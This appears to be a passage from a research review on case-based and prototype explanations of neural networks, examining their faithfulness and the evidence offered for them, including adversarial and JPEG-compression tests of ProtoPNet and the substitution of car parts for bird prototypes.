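Here θ̂ is the vector of trained parameters, and *L* is the model's error on *z*. The gradient ∇ is the slope of that error with respect to the parameters, and the matrix *H* describes how sharply the average training error curves. One can estimate the change in the output for any new input from the shift in the parameters.

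To see how the estimate works and how it can go wrong, suppose a model has a single parameter and always predicts the average of its training examples. If the examples are 2, 4, 6 and 12, the parameter is 6. With *L* as half the squared error, *H* is 1 and the slope for the example 12 is 6 − 12 = −6. The formula estimates that deleting this example will change the parameter by −6/4, or −1.5. The average of the other three numbers is 4, so the real change is −2. Akbarnejad and colleagues call this kind of gap between the estimate and actual retraining a weakness of the method.

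Influence functions estimate the causal effect of training examples on a prediction, which a search for neighbours does not measure. But this effect concerns how the model was trained, and a person may not be able to use it to understand a particular decision. The most influential example could be a mislabelled photograph that looks nothing like the input. Even if it does look similar, its influence score doesn't show which of its features the network learned from.

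### Dodge's objection

Jonathan Dodge, a computer scientist who had previously built case-based explanations himself, conjectures in the short paper *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (2022) that nobody should deploy them unless the classifier is a nearest-neighbour method or something like it. His main reason is *soundness*, the requirement that an explanation contain nothing false about the system. For example, "Most people like you reoffended, so the program predicts that you will" describes a program that counts similar people. If the program did something else, the explanation is false even if the count is accurate. In an earlier public talk, Dodge said that designers who give such unsound explanations "are lying to people".

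Dodge also argues that a display of neighbours leaves out the decision boundary, which an explanation can draw on along with the input and the training data. The same change to an input may reverse the decision near the boundary but leave it unchanged far away. The distance to a neighbour therefore means little to someone who doesn't know where the boundary is. Dodge prefers explanations that help to locate it, such as telling a defendant that the prediction would have been different if he had been in his thirties.

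Missing information makes distances even less meaningful. The position of the pieces describes a chess game almost completely, so similar moves are often good in similar positions. But two drivers with the same age and mileage may differ in how much they drink, which an insurer's table might not record. Dodge accepts that missing features probably harm every style of explanation, but expects them to harm distance-based explanations most.

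The objection about soundness applies only if the designer offers the cases as an explanation of how the network reached its output. A designer who offers them to justify the output or to find bad training data makes no such claim.

### Explanations that refute themselves

Dodge's doubts grew out of an earlier experiment. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression to predict rearrest from the COMPAS data. Logistic regression is not a neural network. It adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. The model used race, age band, number of prior convictions, seriousness of the charge and any juvenile convictions. To explain a prediction by cases, a program looked for training records with exactly the same values for these features and reported how many had the predicted label.

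For 16% of the test items, fewer than half of the similar cases had the predicted outcome. Dodge calls such explanations *self-refuting*, since they imply that the model predicts a person will reoffend because most people like him did not. For 24% of the items, the share was between 45% and 55%, which hardly supports the prediction. This range partly overlaps with that of the first group.

A model that works exactly as designed can produce one. Suppose the training data contain 400 people in four equal groups, and a logistic regression uses only age and prior convictions.

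| Group | Reoffended, out of 100 | Model's probability | Prediction | Identical cases with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or over, no convictions | 38 | 20% | No | 62% |
| 30 or over, convictions | 42 | 60% | Yes | 42% |
| Under 30, no convictions | 22 | 40% | No | 78% |
| Under 30, convictions | 98 | 80% | Yes | 98% |

These probabilities are the best fit this kind of model can achieve. It must give prior convictions the same weight at every age, and the high reoffending rate among younger people with convictions pulls that weight up to 1.79. For an older man with convictions, the model adds 1.79 to a starting value of −1.39. The total of about 0.41 corresponds to a probability of 60%, so the model predicts that he will reoffend. The case-based explanation shows that 58 of the 100 people identical to him did not reoffend, so a nearest-neighbour vote among them would have predicted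 that he would not.

The explanation for a younger man with convictions looks excellent because 98 of the 100 people in cases identical to his reoffended. But the model made both predictions by adding weights, not by counting similar cases. The contradiction exposes this mismatch between the explanation and the model's method, which is present in all four rows.

The 16% figure doesn't apply to neural networks. The model was only 67% accurate, and its features were so coarse that people with identical records often had different outcomes. A well-trained image network tends to group examples of the same class in its later layers, so the neighbours will usually have the predicted label. Explanations in which the neighbours contradict the prediction are therefore rarer, but this doesn't make the remaining explanations sound.

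### Matching the twin to the network

One reply to Dodge is to make the case-based half behave so much like the network that its cases can stand in for the network's reasons. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compare examples by what each feature *contributes* to the output. In a linear model, the contribution of feature *i* is

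$$c_i = x_i w_i$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's value and *w<sub>i</sub>* its weight. Suppose one feature responds to fur and has a weight of 3 for "cat", while another responds to grass and has a weight of 0. Two photographs with values (2, 0) and (2, 5) are 5 apart by their features, but both have contributions of (6, 0), so the new distance between them is zero. The search now ignores the grass, as the network does when it scores "cat". For networks with several layers, Kenny and Keane estimated the contributions with methods normally used to make saliency maps.

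*Agreement* is the share of test items for which the nearest cases gave the same label as the network. Across five tests on image networks, agreement averaged 0.996 with contributions and 0.849 with the unweighted vectors. The largest gain, from 0.705 to 0.984, was in a test with a very deep pretrained network.

Some of this agreement resulted from how the test was set up. Kenny and Keane first removed every training case that the network misclassified, so each remaining case carried the label that the network would give it. They also computed each image's contributions for the class that the network had predicted. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) says that this leads the search to neighbours that the network assigns to the same class as the input. Since the network's labels for the remaining cases are all correct, the search is almost certain to return the network's answer.

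Kenny and Keane removed the misclassified cases to get a clean comparison of weighting methods. When they included those cases, agreement fell but the ranking of the methods barely changed. They also say that whether the cases are good explanations is a separate question from agreement, and that their approach is much closer to justification than to transparency.

In one example, the network mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0, and the three nearest cases were zeros that looked like sixes. A developer would learn from this something useful about the training data. To show that those zeros caused the mistake, the developer would need a further test, such as retraining the network without them.

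GPEX, the method that Akbarnejad and colleagues propose, builds a more elaborate twin. It fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts from similarities to stored examples, to each output of a trained network. The prediction for an input *x* is

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{v}$$

where **k**(*x*) lists the similarities between *x* and the stored examples, *K* holds the similarities among those examples, σ² is a small constant, *I* is the identity matrix and **v** starts out as the network's own outputs for them. Akbarnejad and colleagues then display the ten most similar examples, with heat maps of the regions that make each pair alike. For one photograph of a dog, the maps highlighted a collar, a human finger and a baby beside the dog, and they concluded that the network's decisions were unreliable.

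GPEX uses correlation to measure how well the Gaussian process matches the network, which it calls "faithfulness". The correlation was almost perfect on three of four image datasets and lower on the fourth, which had only 2,000 images. But the similarities come from a new mapping that GPEX trains to reproduce the network's outputs, so the collar might matter to the new mapping and not to the network. The ten displayed examples also don't fully explain the Gaussian process, because the inverse matrix makes the weight of each example depend on all the others. The two models disagreed mostly when the network's top scores were close together or all near zero, and users have the most reason to question those decisions.

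### Letting the cases decide

Another reply is to change the classifier so that the explanation becomes true. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) do this in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* with a method they call EBE-DNN. They trained an image network, ResNet18, froze it, discarded everything after a chosen layer, and let the nearest training examples in that layer's latent space vote on the label. Papernot and McDaniel had combined the votes of several layers, whereas EBE-DNN uses one layer and as few as ten neighbours. Each of the ten has one-tenth of the vote, so a user can see every example that counted towards the label.

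The vote was about as accurate as the original network on handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs when Dong and colleagues picked a suitable layer. The choice of layer mattered much more than the number of neighbours. The middle layers did best for digits and clothing. For the colour photographs, layers 16 and 19 matched the original network, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes.

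The cases also changed with the layer. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the early layers returned images with similar colours and textures. The middle layers returned cars with a similar bonnet and headlights, and the deepest layers returned some vehicles that looked quite different from the original. Depending on the layer, a person could infer that the network relied on colour, on the shape of the front, or on something common to all cars. All of these layers contributed to the original network's decision, and the accuracy of a vote at one layer can't establish which layer's cases best represent that decision.

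EBE-DNN meets Dodge's condition only for the new classifier. Dong and colleagues compared its overall accuracy with the original network's, which doesn't show how often the two gave the same answer for the same image. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of images if they misclassify different ones.

Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, go further and express the nearest-neighbour rule itself as a network. Their method, NN-kNN, doesn't translate an existing network into cases. It trains a new one, in which each stored case *c* has its own radius *b<sub>c</sub>* and feature weights *w<sub>cj</sub>*. For an input *q*, the network computes

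$$a_c = b_c - \sum_j w_{cj}\, \delta_j(q, c)$$

where δ<sub>*j*</sub> is the difference between the input and the case on feature *j*. A function then turns *a<sub>c</sub>* into an activation between 0 and 1. Cases within their radius become active, and cases well outside it have almost no effect. Each active case adds its activation, multiplied by a learned case weight, to the score of its class. Training can adjust all of these numbers together with the encoder.

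On the colour photographs, NN-kNN was 68.8% accurate, against 68.9% for an ordinary network with the same kind of encoder. Both networks were small. Akbarnejad and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that reached 95.4% on the same dataset, so the near-tie doesn't show that NN-kNN is as accurate as stronger models. When Ye and colleagues attached NN-kNN to an encoder they had already trained and frozen, its accuracy fell to 58.5%, below the 64.7% of a plain nearest-neighbour vote with the same encoder. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, however, NN-kNN did best with the frozen encoder.

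The active cases determine the output, but some are easier to understand than others. For the review "I loved looking at this movie", the most active case was "I loved this film", with an activation of 0.47. The next, at 0.17, was a sarcastic negative review with no obvious connection to the input.

The reasons were easier to see in an artificial dataset, where each item had two numbers, *x* and *y*. Only *x* mattered when *x* was below 100, and only *y* mattered otherwise. NN-kNN learned one set of weights that ignored *x* and another that ignored *y*, so the weights showed what made two cases alike. For photographs, however, the weights apply to 128 unnamed features learned by the encoder. Ye and colleagues left a formal evaluation of interpretability to later work.

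### What agreement in outputs proves

If a twin gives a different label from the network, its cases support an answer that the network did not give, so a designer should not show them as an explanation. At an agreement of 0.98, this would happen for 200 of 10,000 images. High agreement shows that the twin can predict the network's answers for inputs like those in the test, which is useful when the network is slow or hard to inspect.

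Agreement between a network and its case-based twin doesn't show that they use the same information. Suppose that the network recognises gulls by the sea behind them and the twin recognises them by their plumage. If the test photographs show every gull, and no other bird, in front of the sea, the two will agree on every gull. The difference will appear only if they are tested on other photographs, such as one of a gull in a car park.

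Other kinds of explanation have similar limits. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear model that closely imitated a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs, with a score of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did, so it had missed part of what made the network accurate. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines models that add a layer of named concepts to a trained network, and confirms that good predictions are not enough to show that the layer has captured those concepts.

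Methods such as EBE-DNN and NN-kNN avoid the problem of imitation because they use the cases to produce the answer. The user still has to work out which similarities made each case relevant.

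## What evidence is usually offered for claims of explainability?

Even when a network computes its answers from the cases it displays, as ProtoPNet does, its designers need evidence that people can understand the comparisons. So does anyone else who calls a model explainable. Published papers offer five main kinds:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy close to an ordinary network's | The design costs little accuracy | Whether anyone can follow the decisions |
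| Selected pictures | Some explanations look sensible | How typical they are |
| Automatic scores | Explanations have a measurable property, such as being short | Whether the property helps people or reflects how the model decides |
| People's ratings | People find the explanations clear or convincing | Whether the explanations are true |
| People's measured performance | People can do a certain task with the explanations | Whether they could do it as well without them, unless the study checks |

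### Accuracy and selected pictures

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard image networks and compared each version with the ordinary network, using the same cropped photographs from CUB. ProtoPNet was more accurate with two, VGG16 (76.1% against 74.6%) and VGG19 (78.0% against 75.1%), and less accurate with the other four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, similar to some of the best bird classifiers of the time. Chen and colleagues say that the combined network has the same interpretable form as a single one. Its arithmetic is just as simple, but each species has 30 prototypes instead of ten.

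Chen and colleagues pointed to a reasoning process "qualitatively similar to that of humans" instead of trying to measure interpretability. They supported this description with the network's design and with pictures, and did not test it on people. Other researchers had scored the units of a network by how well the image regions that activate each unit overlap with labelled objects and parts, but Chen and colleagues considered the existing labels unsuitable for bird species.

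One set of pictures shows the patches closest to three of the prototypes: the heads of black-footed albatrosses, the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers and the feet of a gull. Chen and colleagues add that the patches closest to a prototype generally all show the same thing. Three prototypes out of 2,000 can't establish that, especially when the designers picked them. Pictures are more useful for finding faults, since a single one can reveal a bad prototype, such as ProtoTree's green leaf.

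### Automatic scores

The simplest automatic score is the number of prototypes behind a decision, which is far lower for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet. The count depends on which prototypes the designer includes. Suppose a species' score of 16 comes from ten prototypes, three contributing 4, 3 and 2 points and the other seven contributing 1 point each. Displaying only the top three reduces the count to three, but they account for only 9 of the 16 points.

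A short explanation may also be harder to understand. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) showed 15 people sets of prototypes and asked which of ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles, each set belonged to. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. The task put ProtoTree at a disadvantage because its prototypes don't belong to particular classes, and the early ones on a path may have little to do with the final label.

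*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduced two scores based on where prototypes match test photographs. Both scores use CUB's labels for the positions of 15 bird parts. For each test photograph of a prototype's species, a program finds the point that best matches the prototype, draws a 72-by-72-pixel box around it, and records which labelled parts fall inside.

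The *consistency score* is the share of prototypes that keep landing on the same part:

$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left\{\max_i a_{ij} \geq 0.8\right\}$$

Here *M* is the number of prototypes, and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of photographs in which part *i* falls inside the box for prototype *j*. The term in braces is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The *stability score* measures how often the box contains exactly the same parts after the program adds random noise to the photograph, averaged over all prototypes.

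Suppose a network has two prototypes, A and B, for a species with ten test photographs. A's box contains the bill in nine photographs, so A is consistent. B's box contains the bill in four, a wing in four and the feet in two, so B is inconsistent. One of the two prototypes is consistent, so the consistency score is 50%. If noise leaves the parts in A's box unchanged in eight photographs and those in B's box unchanged in six, the stability score is the average of 80% and 60%, or 70%.

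ProtoPNet did poorly on consistency, scoring between 15.1% and 31.6% across five encoders. Its stability was between 53.8% and 60.4%. Chen and colleagues may still be right about the patches closest to each prototype, since Huang and colleagues looked at every test photograph of the species. But users of the network will see ordinary photographs as well as the best matches. With the ResNet-34 encoder, ProtoPNet was 79.2% accurate although only 15.1% of its prototypes were consistent, so good accuracy is weak evidence that the prototypes stand for recognisable parts.

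Huang and colleagues then modified ProtoPNet and raised consistency to between 56.5% and 72.0%. They also found that networks with higher scores tended to be more accurate. This improves where the prototypes land, but the boxes are too large to show exactly what a prototype responds to. Each box covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, so a box around a bird's head could contain the bill, an eye and the crown together.

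A model could do well on all these scores even if its explanations were unfaithful. Suppose the network that recognises gulls from the sea in the background is paired with a separate program, which finds the bill in each photograph and displays it beside the bill of a stored gull. The display uses only one prototype, marks the bill every time, and barely moves when someone adds noise to the photograph. Adding it doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, because the network doesn't use the bill to make its decisions.

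Real results also show that prototypes can score well without producing the decision. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) describes a method that adds prototypes to explain a network after training. The method beat earlier part-prototype networks by 3.8 to 9.4 points on consistency with four encoders, and by 11 to 23.7 points on stability with a slightly different set of four. Conversely, a prototype that accurately shows what the network responds to can score badly. If a network responds to any sharp dark edge, its prototype will land on a wing in one photograph and a tail in the next.

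*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) divides the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. In this scheme, the number of prototypes measures compactness, stability under noise measures continuity, and consistency measures how well a feature matches a human concept. Faithfulness, which the paper calls correctness, is a separate property that requires different tests, such as altering the explanation inside the model to see whether the output changes.

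### How often researchers test explanations on people

The same survey covers 312 papers that introduced methods for explaining models, published at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable. Some quantitative evaluation appeared in 58%, and this share rose slightly over the years. Only 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, involved experts in the relevant field. Some authors skipped measurement because they considered their model inherently interpretable.

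A newer count gives a much lower figure. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and read the 253 papers that remained. In 128 of them, or 0.7% of the full collection, researchers had tested an explanation on people.

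The two surveys don't show that user testing collapsed, because they counted it differently. Nauta and colleagues classified every paper in a selective group, while Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts and would have missed any user study not described there in their search terms. Their 0.7% is best read as a minimum. They calculate that even if their search had missed nine out of ten user studies, the true figure would be only 7%.

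Many of the studies they did find were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. In many, the researchers only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

Work on cases and prototypes has the same gap. For their 2019 survey of networks paired with case-based programs, Keane and Kenny checked the titles and abstracts of 1,102 search results and read 90 papers in full. Among all the papers they examined, they found fewer than five that adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, still considered the interpretability of part-prototype networks for users insufficiently explored, and ran experiments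 to address this. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, found no comprehensive overview of how to evaluate these networks and wrote one.

### What researchers ask people

Ratings and measured performance can give different impressions of the same explanations. The 15 people who did well at guessing ProtoPNet's classes rated only 27% of its prototypes as fully useful for identifying the class. Neither result shows how the network decides. Labelled photographs of snowmobiles would let people guess "snowmobile" just as well, even if the network had never used them. Asking people to predict a model's output or notice its mistakes comes closer to testing whether they understand it.

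In medical studies, researchers can at least put the questions to experts. In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a prototype network to assign 71 labels, including irregular rhythms and signs of heart attack, to electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Two physicians independently rated every prototype in the final model on criteria including its clarity and how well it represented its class. Sethi and colleagues report that the physicians found the prototypes representative and clear.

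This is better evidence than a few selected pictures because the physicians saw all the prototypes and had the training to judge them. But there were only two physicians, and the network could still match a textbook recording to new ones by some electrical interference they share. Sethi and colleagues call the review "initial evidence" that the explanations fit clinical expectations. Their stronger claim, that such explanations are "inherently faithful" to the network's "internal decision process", rests on the network's design.

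In a later study, reported in *ProtoSSL* (2026), seven final-year medical students judged explanations from two prototype networks for electrocardiograms. The researchers used only recordings that both networks had classified correctly, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't influence the students. This makes the comparison fairer, but the study therefore can't show whether an explanation would help a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis.

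Other recent methods keep an ordinary network and add prototypes afterwards. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, don't even use real cases. Their method rotates the network's latent space so that, ideally, each number in a vector responds to one visual concept. An image generator then produces pictures that strongly activate that number. The method also rotates the weights of the last layer, so the network's output stays the same:

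$$(W U^{\top})(U \mathbf{z}) = W \mathbf{z}$$

Here **z** is the vector, *W* holds the weights and *U* is the rotation. Borycki and colleagues say that this "mathematically guarantees absolute faithfulness to the classifier's original predictions". It does guarantee the same predictions, but so would any other rotation, and different rotations can divide the credit for a score differently among the features. The equation is therefore no reason to believe one division over another. Suppose **z** is (1, 1) and the weights for a class are (3, 3). The class score is 3 + 3 = 6, with equal credit for both features. After a 45-degree rotation, the vector is (√2, 0) and the weights are (3√2, 0), so the score is still 6 but all the credit goes to one feature.

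Borycki and colleagues also ran an unpaid online questionnaire, but don't report how many people answered it. People rated how closely the generated pictures resembled the input image, whether the pictured features were visible in it, and whether the pictures for one concept belonged together. In another task, they saw one explanation that started from the classes the network had activated most strongly and one that started from random classes, and chose which matched the image better. For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, they chose the non-random explanation 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But people could do this task without knowing anything about the network, for example by seeing a tortoise in the image and choosing the tortoise-like pictures.

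Borycki and colleagues also report that people compared three methods on how well they reflected the model's decision process. According to the sample question, however, people chose the set of pictures that best explained the input image. The average ranks were close, at 1.85 for ProDG and 1.95 and 2.20 for the other two methods. Borycki and colleagues also report inconsistent statistics, treating the gap of 0.10 between the first two as significant but not the gap of 0.35 between the first and last.

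Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, apply a similar rotation to networks that label every pixel of an image, and illustrate each concept with patches of real training images. They collected 26 valid responses from people aged 20 to 50 with no specific background. The participants used a scale from 1 to 5 to answer three questions:

- How similar is the prototype to something visible in the image? The average was 3.15, and a rating of 3 meant "partially similar".
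- Do the prototypes in a row share a coherent visual idea? The average was 3.56.
- Can you actually see the prototype's feature in the image? The average was 3.60, and a rating of 3 meant "hard to tell".

All three averages were significantly above 3, but the similarity result only just passed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.043). The calculation also treated several ratings from the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

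Adamczyk and colleagues conclude that their examples, experiments and user studies "confirm the fidelity, clarity, and human-understandability" of the explanations. The user ratings give modest support for clarity, but they can't support fidelity, because none of the three questions was about the network's decision. The unchanged predictions don't support fidelity either, because the network made exactly the same predictions before they optimised the rotation, when the method displayed what they describe as random, uninterpretable patches.

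## Does the model see the same likeness that a person sees?

People who rate a pair of matching patches compare them by eye, but the network matched them by comparing two vectors. Looking at the patches explains the match only if the two comparisons agree. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues state that for ProtoPNet to be interpretable, the network must score two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person.

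One argument is that people can explain a judgement to each other by pointing at matching parts because they find the parts alike for the same reasons. If a network matches parts for different reasons, a person would have to interpret its vectors to understand the match, and nobody can do that.

The condition is too weak for this argument because a person and a network can agree for different reasons, just as a network and its case-based twin can. If every bird with a hooked bill stood in strong light, a network that compared brightness would always agree with a person who compared bills. The condition is also too strict. A person who was told that a network ignored colour could easily follow it, even though it would match red birds with blue ones. A single counterexample therefore matters less than whether a viewer could notice the mismatch or learn its cause.

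### A head on a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on CUB, each with a different encoder, and looked for patches that the network scores as similar but that look different to people. They took a test photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head had matched a head, and picked a second spot, such as the stomach. A program repeatedly adjusted the pixels in both places to raise the prototype's similarity score at the second spot and lower it at the head. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so people could not see the change.

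In one example, the network then matched the head prototype with the stomach, with a higher similarity than for the real head. Hoffmann and colleagues used only photographs whose species the network identified correctly before and after the change, so a user would have had no wrong label to make them suspicious.

To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two encoders and tried to move the five most similar prototypes to arbitrary other places. At least one prototype moved in 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and in 93.0% with the other.

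Researchers already knew that tiny, calculated changes can fool neural networks, and Hoffmann and colleagues call this result "not overly surprising". The percentages show that the encoder can give a head and a stomach nearly the same vector, but they don't measure how often ordinary matches go wrong, because nobody produces such calculated noise by accident.

### What compression did to the matches

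The other experiment used JPEG compression instead of calculated noise. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail, and leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, heavily compressed all their training photographs, and trained ProtoPNets on these together with the unaltered photographs of the other 100. A similar difference between classes could arise by accident if a hospital collected scans of sick patients from one machine and scans of healthy patients from another.

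When the networks classified compressed test photographs of these species, the matches looked sensible, with heads matched to heads. Hoffmann and colleagues then gave the networks the uncompressed originals, and the similarity scores dropped sharply, although a person would see the same bird. In the photographs they examined in detail, the prototypes that ranked highest for the compressed version also generally no longer ranked highest for the original.

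The three networks relied heavily on the compression. They were between 80.2% and 82.1% accurate when the test photographs were compressed in the same way as the training photographs, but only between 44.8% and 49.6% accurate on the original test photographs. Photographs of half the species were never compressed, so they were identical in both tests. The whole drop therefore came from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

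The explanations did not reveal this. A viewer would have seen a stored head next to a new head and concluded that the network recognised the bird by its head. This failure is more serious than the head matched to a stomach, because anyone can see that match is absurd. Hoffmann and colleagues add that flaws are easy to spot in pictures of birds but harder to spot in medical images, where people might use the network to learn about a disease. They call for caution but accept that ProtoPNets usually give understandable reasons.

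Later evaluations have measured the effects shown in such demonstrations. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), for example, includes scores for how far a prototype's best match moves and how much its similarity changes after small alterations to an image.

### Bird species recognised by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek changed the cases and kept the photographs the same. They trained ProtoViT to recognise the birds in CUB, then ran photographs of cars through the trained encoder. For each bird prototype, they found the car parts whose vectors were most similar to it. They replaced the bird prototypes with these car parts and readjusted the network's final weights. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB.

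The table gives accuracy on CUB for three encoders. In the plain training column, the network used photographs of cars in the ordinary projection step, without the search for the closest substitutes.

| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Unfamiliar birds substituted | Cars substituted | Cars, plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 68.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
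| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 74.5% |

Replacing every bird prototype with car parts lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with the best encoder. Car parts did as well as parts of unfamiliar birds, so whether the substitutes showed birds or cars made no difference to this encoder's accuracy. The smallest encoder lost 6.7 points with car parts, but it also lost 4.8 points with bird parts.

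Some of the new matches have a visible basis. One prototype paired black wings with black car doors, and the blue parts of a lazuli bunting matched blue parts of cars. Others are stranger. The most important evidence that one bird was a least auklet was the similarity between its eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

The substitution works because a prototype affects the calculation only through its vector, so a car door with nearly the same vector as a wing will give nearly the same similarity scores. Even a rather different vector may work, because the final weights can compensate. Suppose that each patch vector has two numbers and a length of 1, and that similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Two species have one bird prototype each, (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, and each species' score is the patch's similarity to its prototype. A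 patch with the vector (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.96 for the first species and 0.28 for the second.

Now replace the prototypes with two car parts whose vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The patch's similarities to them are 0.80 and 0.60. With new weights, the scores are

$$0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.96 \qquad 0.8 \times 0.80 - 0.6 \times 0.60 = 0.28$$

These are the original scores, and the same weights would recover them for any other patch. The prototypes are reference points for locating the patch in the latent space, and different reference points can do this equally well. A real ProtoViT keeps only the best match for each prototype, so new weights can't restore the scores exactly. But it has about 2,000 prototypes, and Baniecki and Biecek chose substitutes close to the originals.

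The car version would also pass the checks that a person can make on an ordinary ProtoViT, since its prototypes come from real photographs and its final sum gives the label. The explanation is accurate in that the network computes its answer from similarities to the car parts shown, but it gives no understandable reason why a headlight should indicate an auklet.

### How much the substitution proves

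A defender of these networks can reply that the replacement was deliberate and required full access to the model, a search for the best substitutes, and further training. Ordinary training ties each prototype to a photograph of the right species. When Baniecki and Biecek simply used car photographs in the projection step, accuracy dropped by about 12.5 points on average, which suggests that what the pictures show matters in normal use.

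This reply has some merit. In plain training, unfamiliar birds lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.9 points, depending on the encoder, and cars lowered it by 9.0 to 15.9. But even the plainly trained car versions identified the right species out of 200 at least 68% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Part of the drop with cars may also come from the training setup. Baniecki and Biecek assigned the car photographs to bird species at random, and each prototype could use only photographs assigned to its own species, whereas the later substitution could use any of them.

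The reply is also an objection to a claim that the experiment doesn't depend on. An ordinary ProtoViT may well match most birds on features that people would accept. But its accuracy and design can't establish this, because the car version has the same design and nearly the same accuracy. Establishing it requires tests of what drives each match.

Looking at the matched patches is a poor test of whether the model sees the same likeness that a person sees. A viewer who sees a bird's eye matched with a headlight is puzzled and looks for an explanation, perhaps that both are round and shiny. If both patches show a bird's eye, the match seems natural, but the viewer is still guessing at what the vectors have in common. Baniecki and Biecek call this tendency to find the expected likeness *visual confirmation bias*, citing among others HIVE, a 2022 study of how people judge such explanations. They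 conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". That is too sweeping as a verdict on every trained network, and they also say that one particular network may look interpretable and another not.

PIP-Net is immune to this substitution because it stores no prototype vectors, but Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone who controls its training can make it change its answers on medical images without the explanations revealing why.

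### Naming the feature behind a match

If the likeness isn't visible, one remedy is to state it in words. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, altered photographs in five ways and measured how a trained ProtoPNet's similarity scores changed. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation, reduced the contrast, warped the shapes with a wave pattern, and smoothed away fine texture. If *g* is the similarity between a prototype and a patch, and *ĝ* is the similarity after one of these changes, the importance of the changed characteristic for that match is

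$$\phi = g - \hat{g}$$

To describe a prototype in general, they average these differences over all the training photographs, weighting each one by the similarity *g*. Suppose a prototype of red feet has a similarity of 5 with one photograph, which falls to 3 when the hue changes. A second photograph shows no feet, so its similarity is only 1 and falls to 0.9. The plain average of the two differences is 1.05, which understates the role of hue because it counts the irrelevant second photograph as much as the first. The weighted average is (5 × 2 + 1 × 0.1) / 6, or about 1.68.

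The method corrected several natural misreadings. For a prototype showing red webbed feet, hue mattered most and shape very little, though a person might expect the prototype to respond to the feet's shape. Its best matches from other species also had red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue had rather low importance, and its best matches were black eyes surrounded by dark and light stripes. Four prototypes for the white pelican looked much the same to a person, but one depended mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

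This is better evidence than inspection because it comes from changing the image and observing the network's response. But the scores can't be checked against an independent record of what the network uses, because none exists. The alterations also overlap, since smoothing away texture can slightly change shapes. Nauta and colleagues tried to make the five changes comparable by adjusting them until each moved the encoder's vectors by the same average distance. They also report no significant difference between the scores from training and test photographs, but the tiny *p*-values they give would normally indicate one. They expected the descriptions to help people predict the network's behaviour but did not test this on people.

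The list of five characteristics also limits the method. A user of the network trained on compressed photographs might learn that texture mattered, but would not learn that the texture came from JPEG compression. The method allows users to add compression to the list, but they would have to suspect it first.

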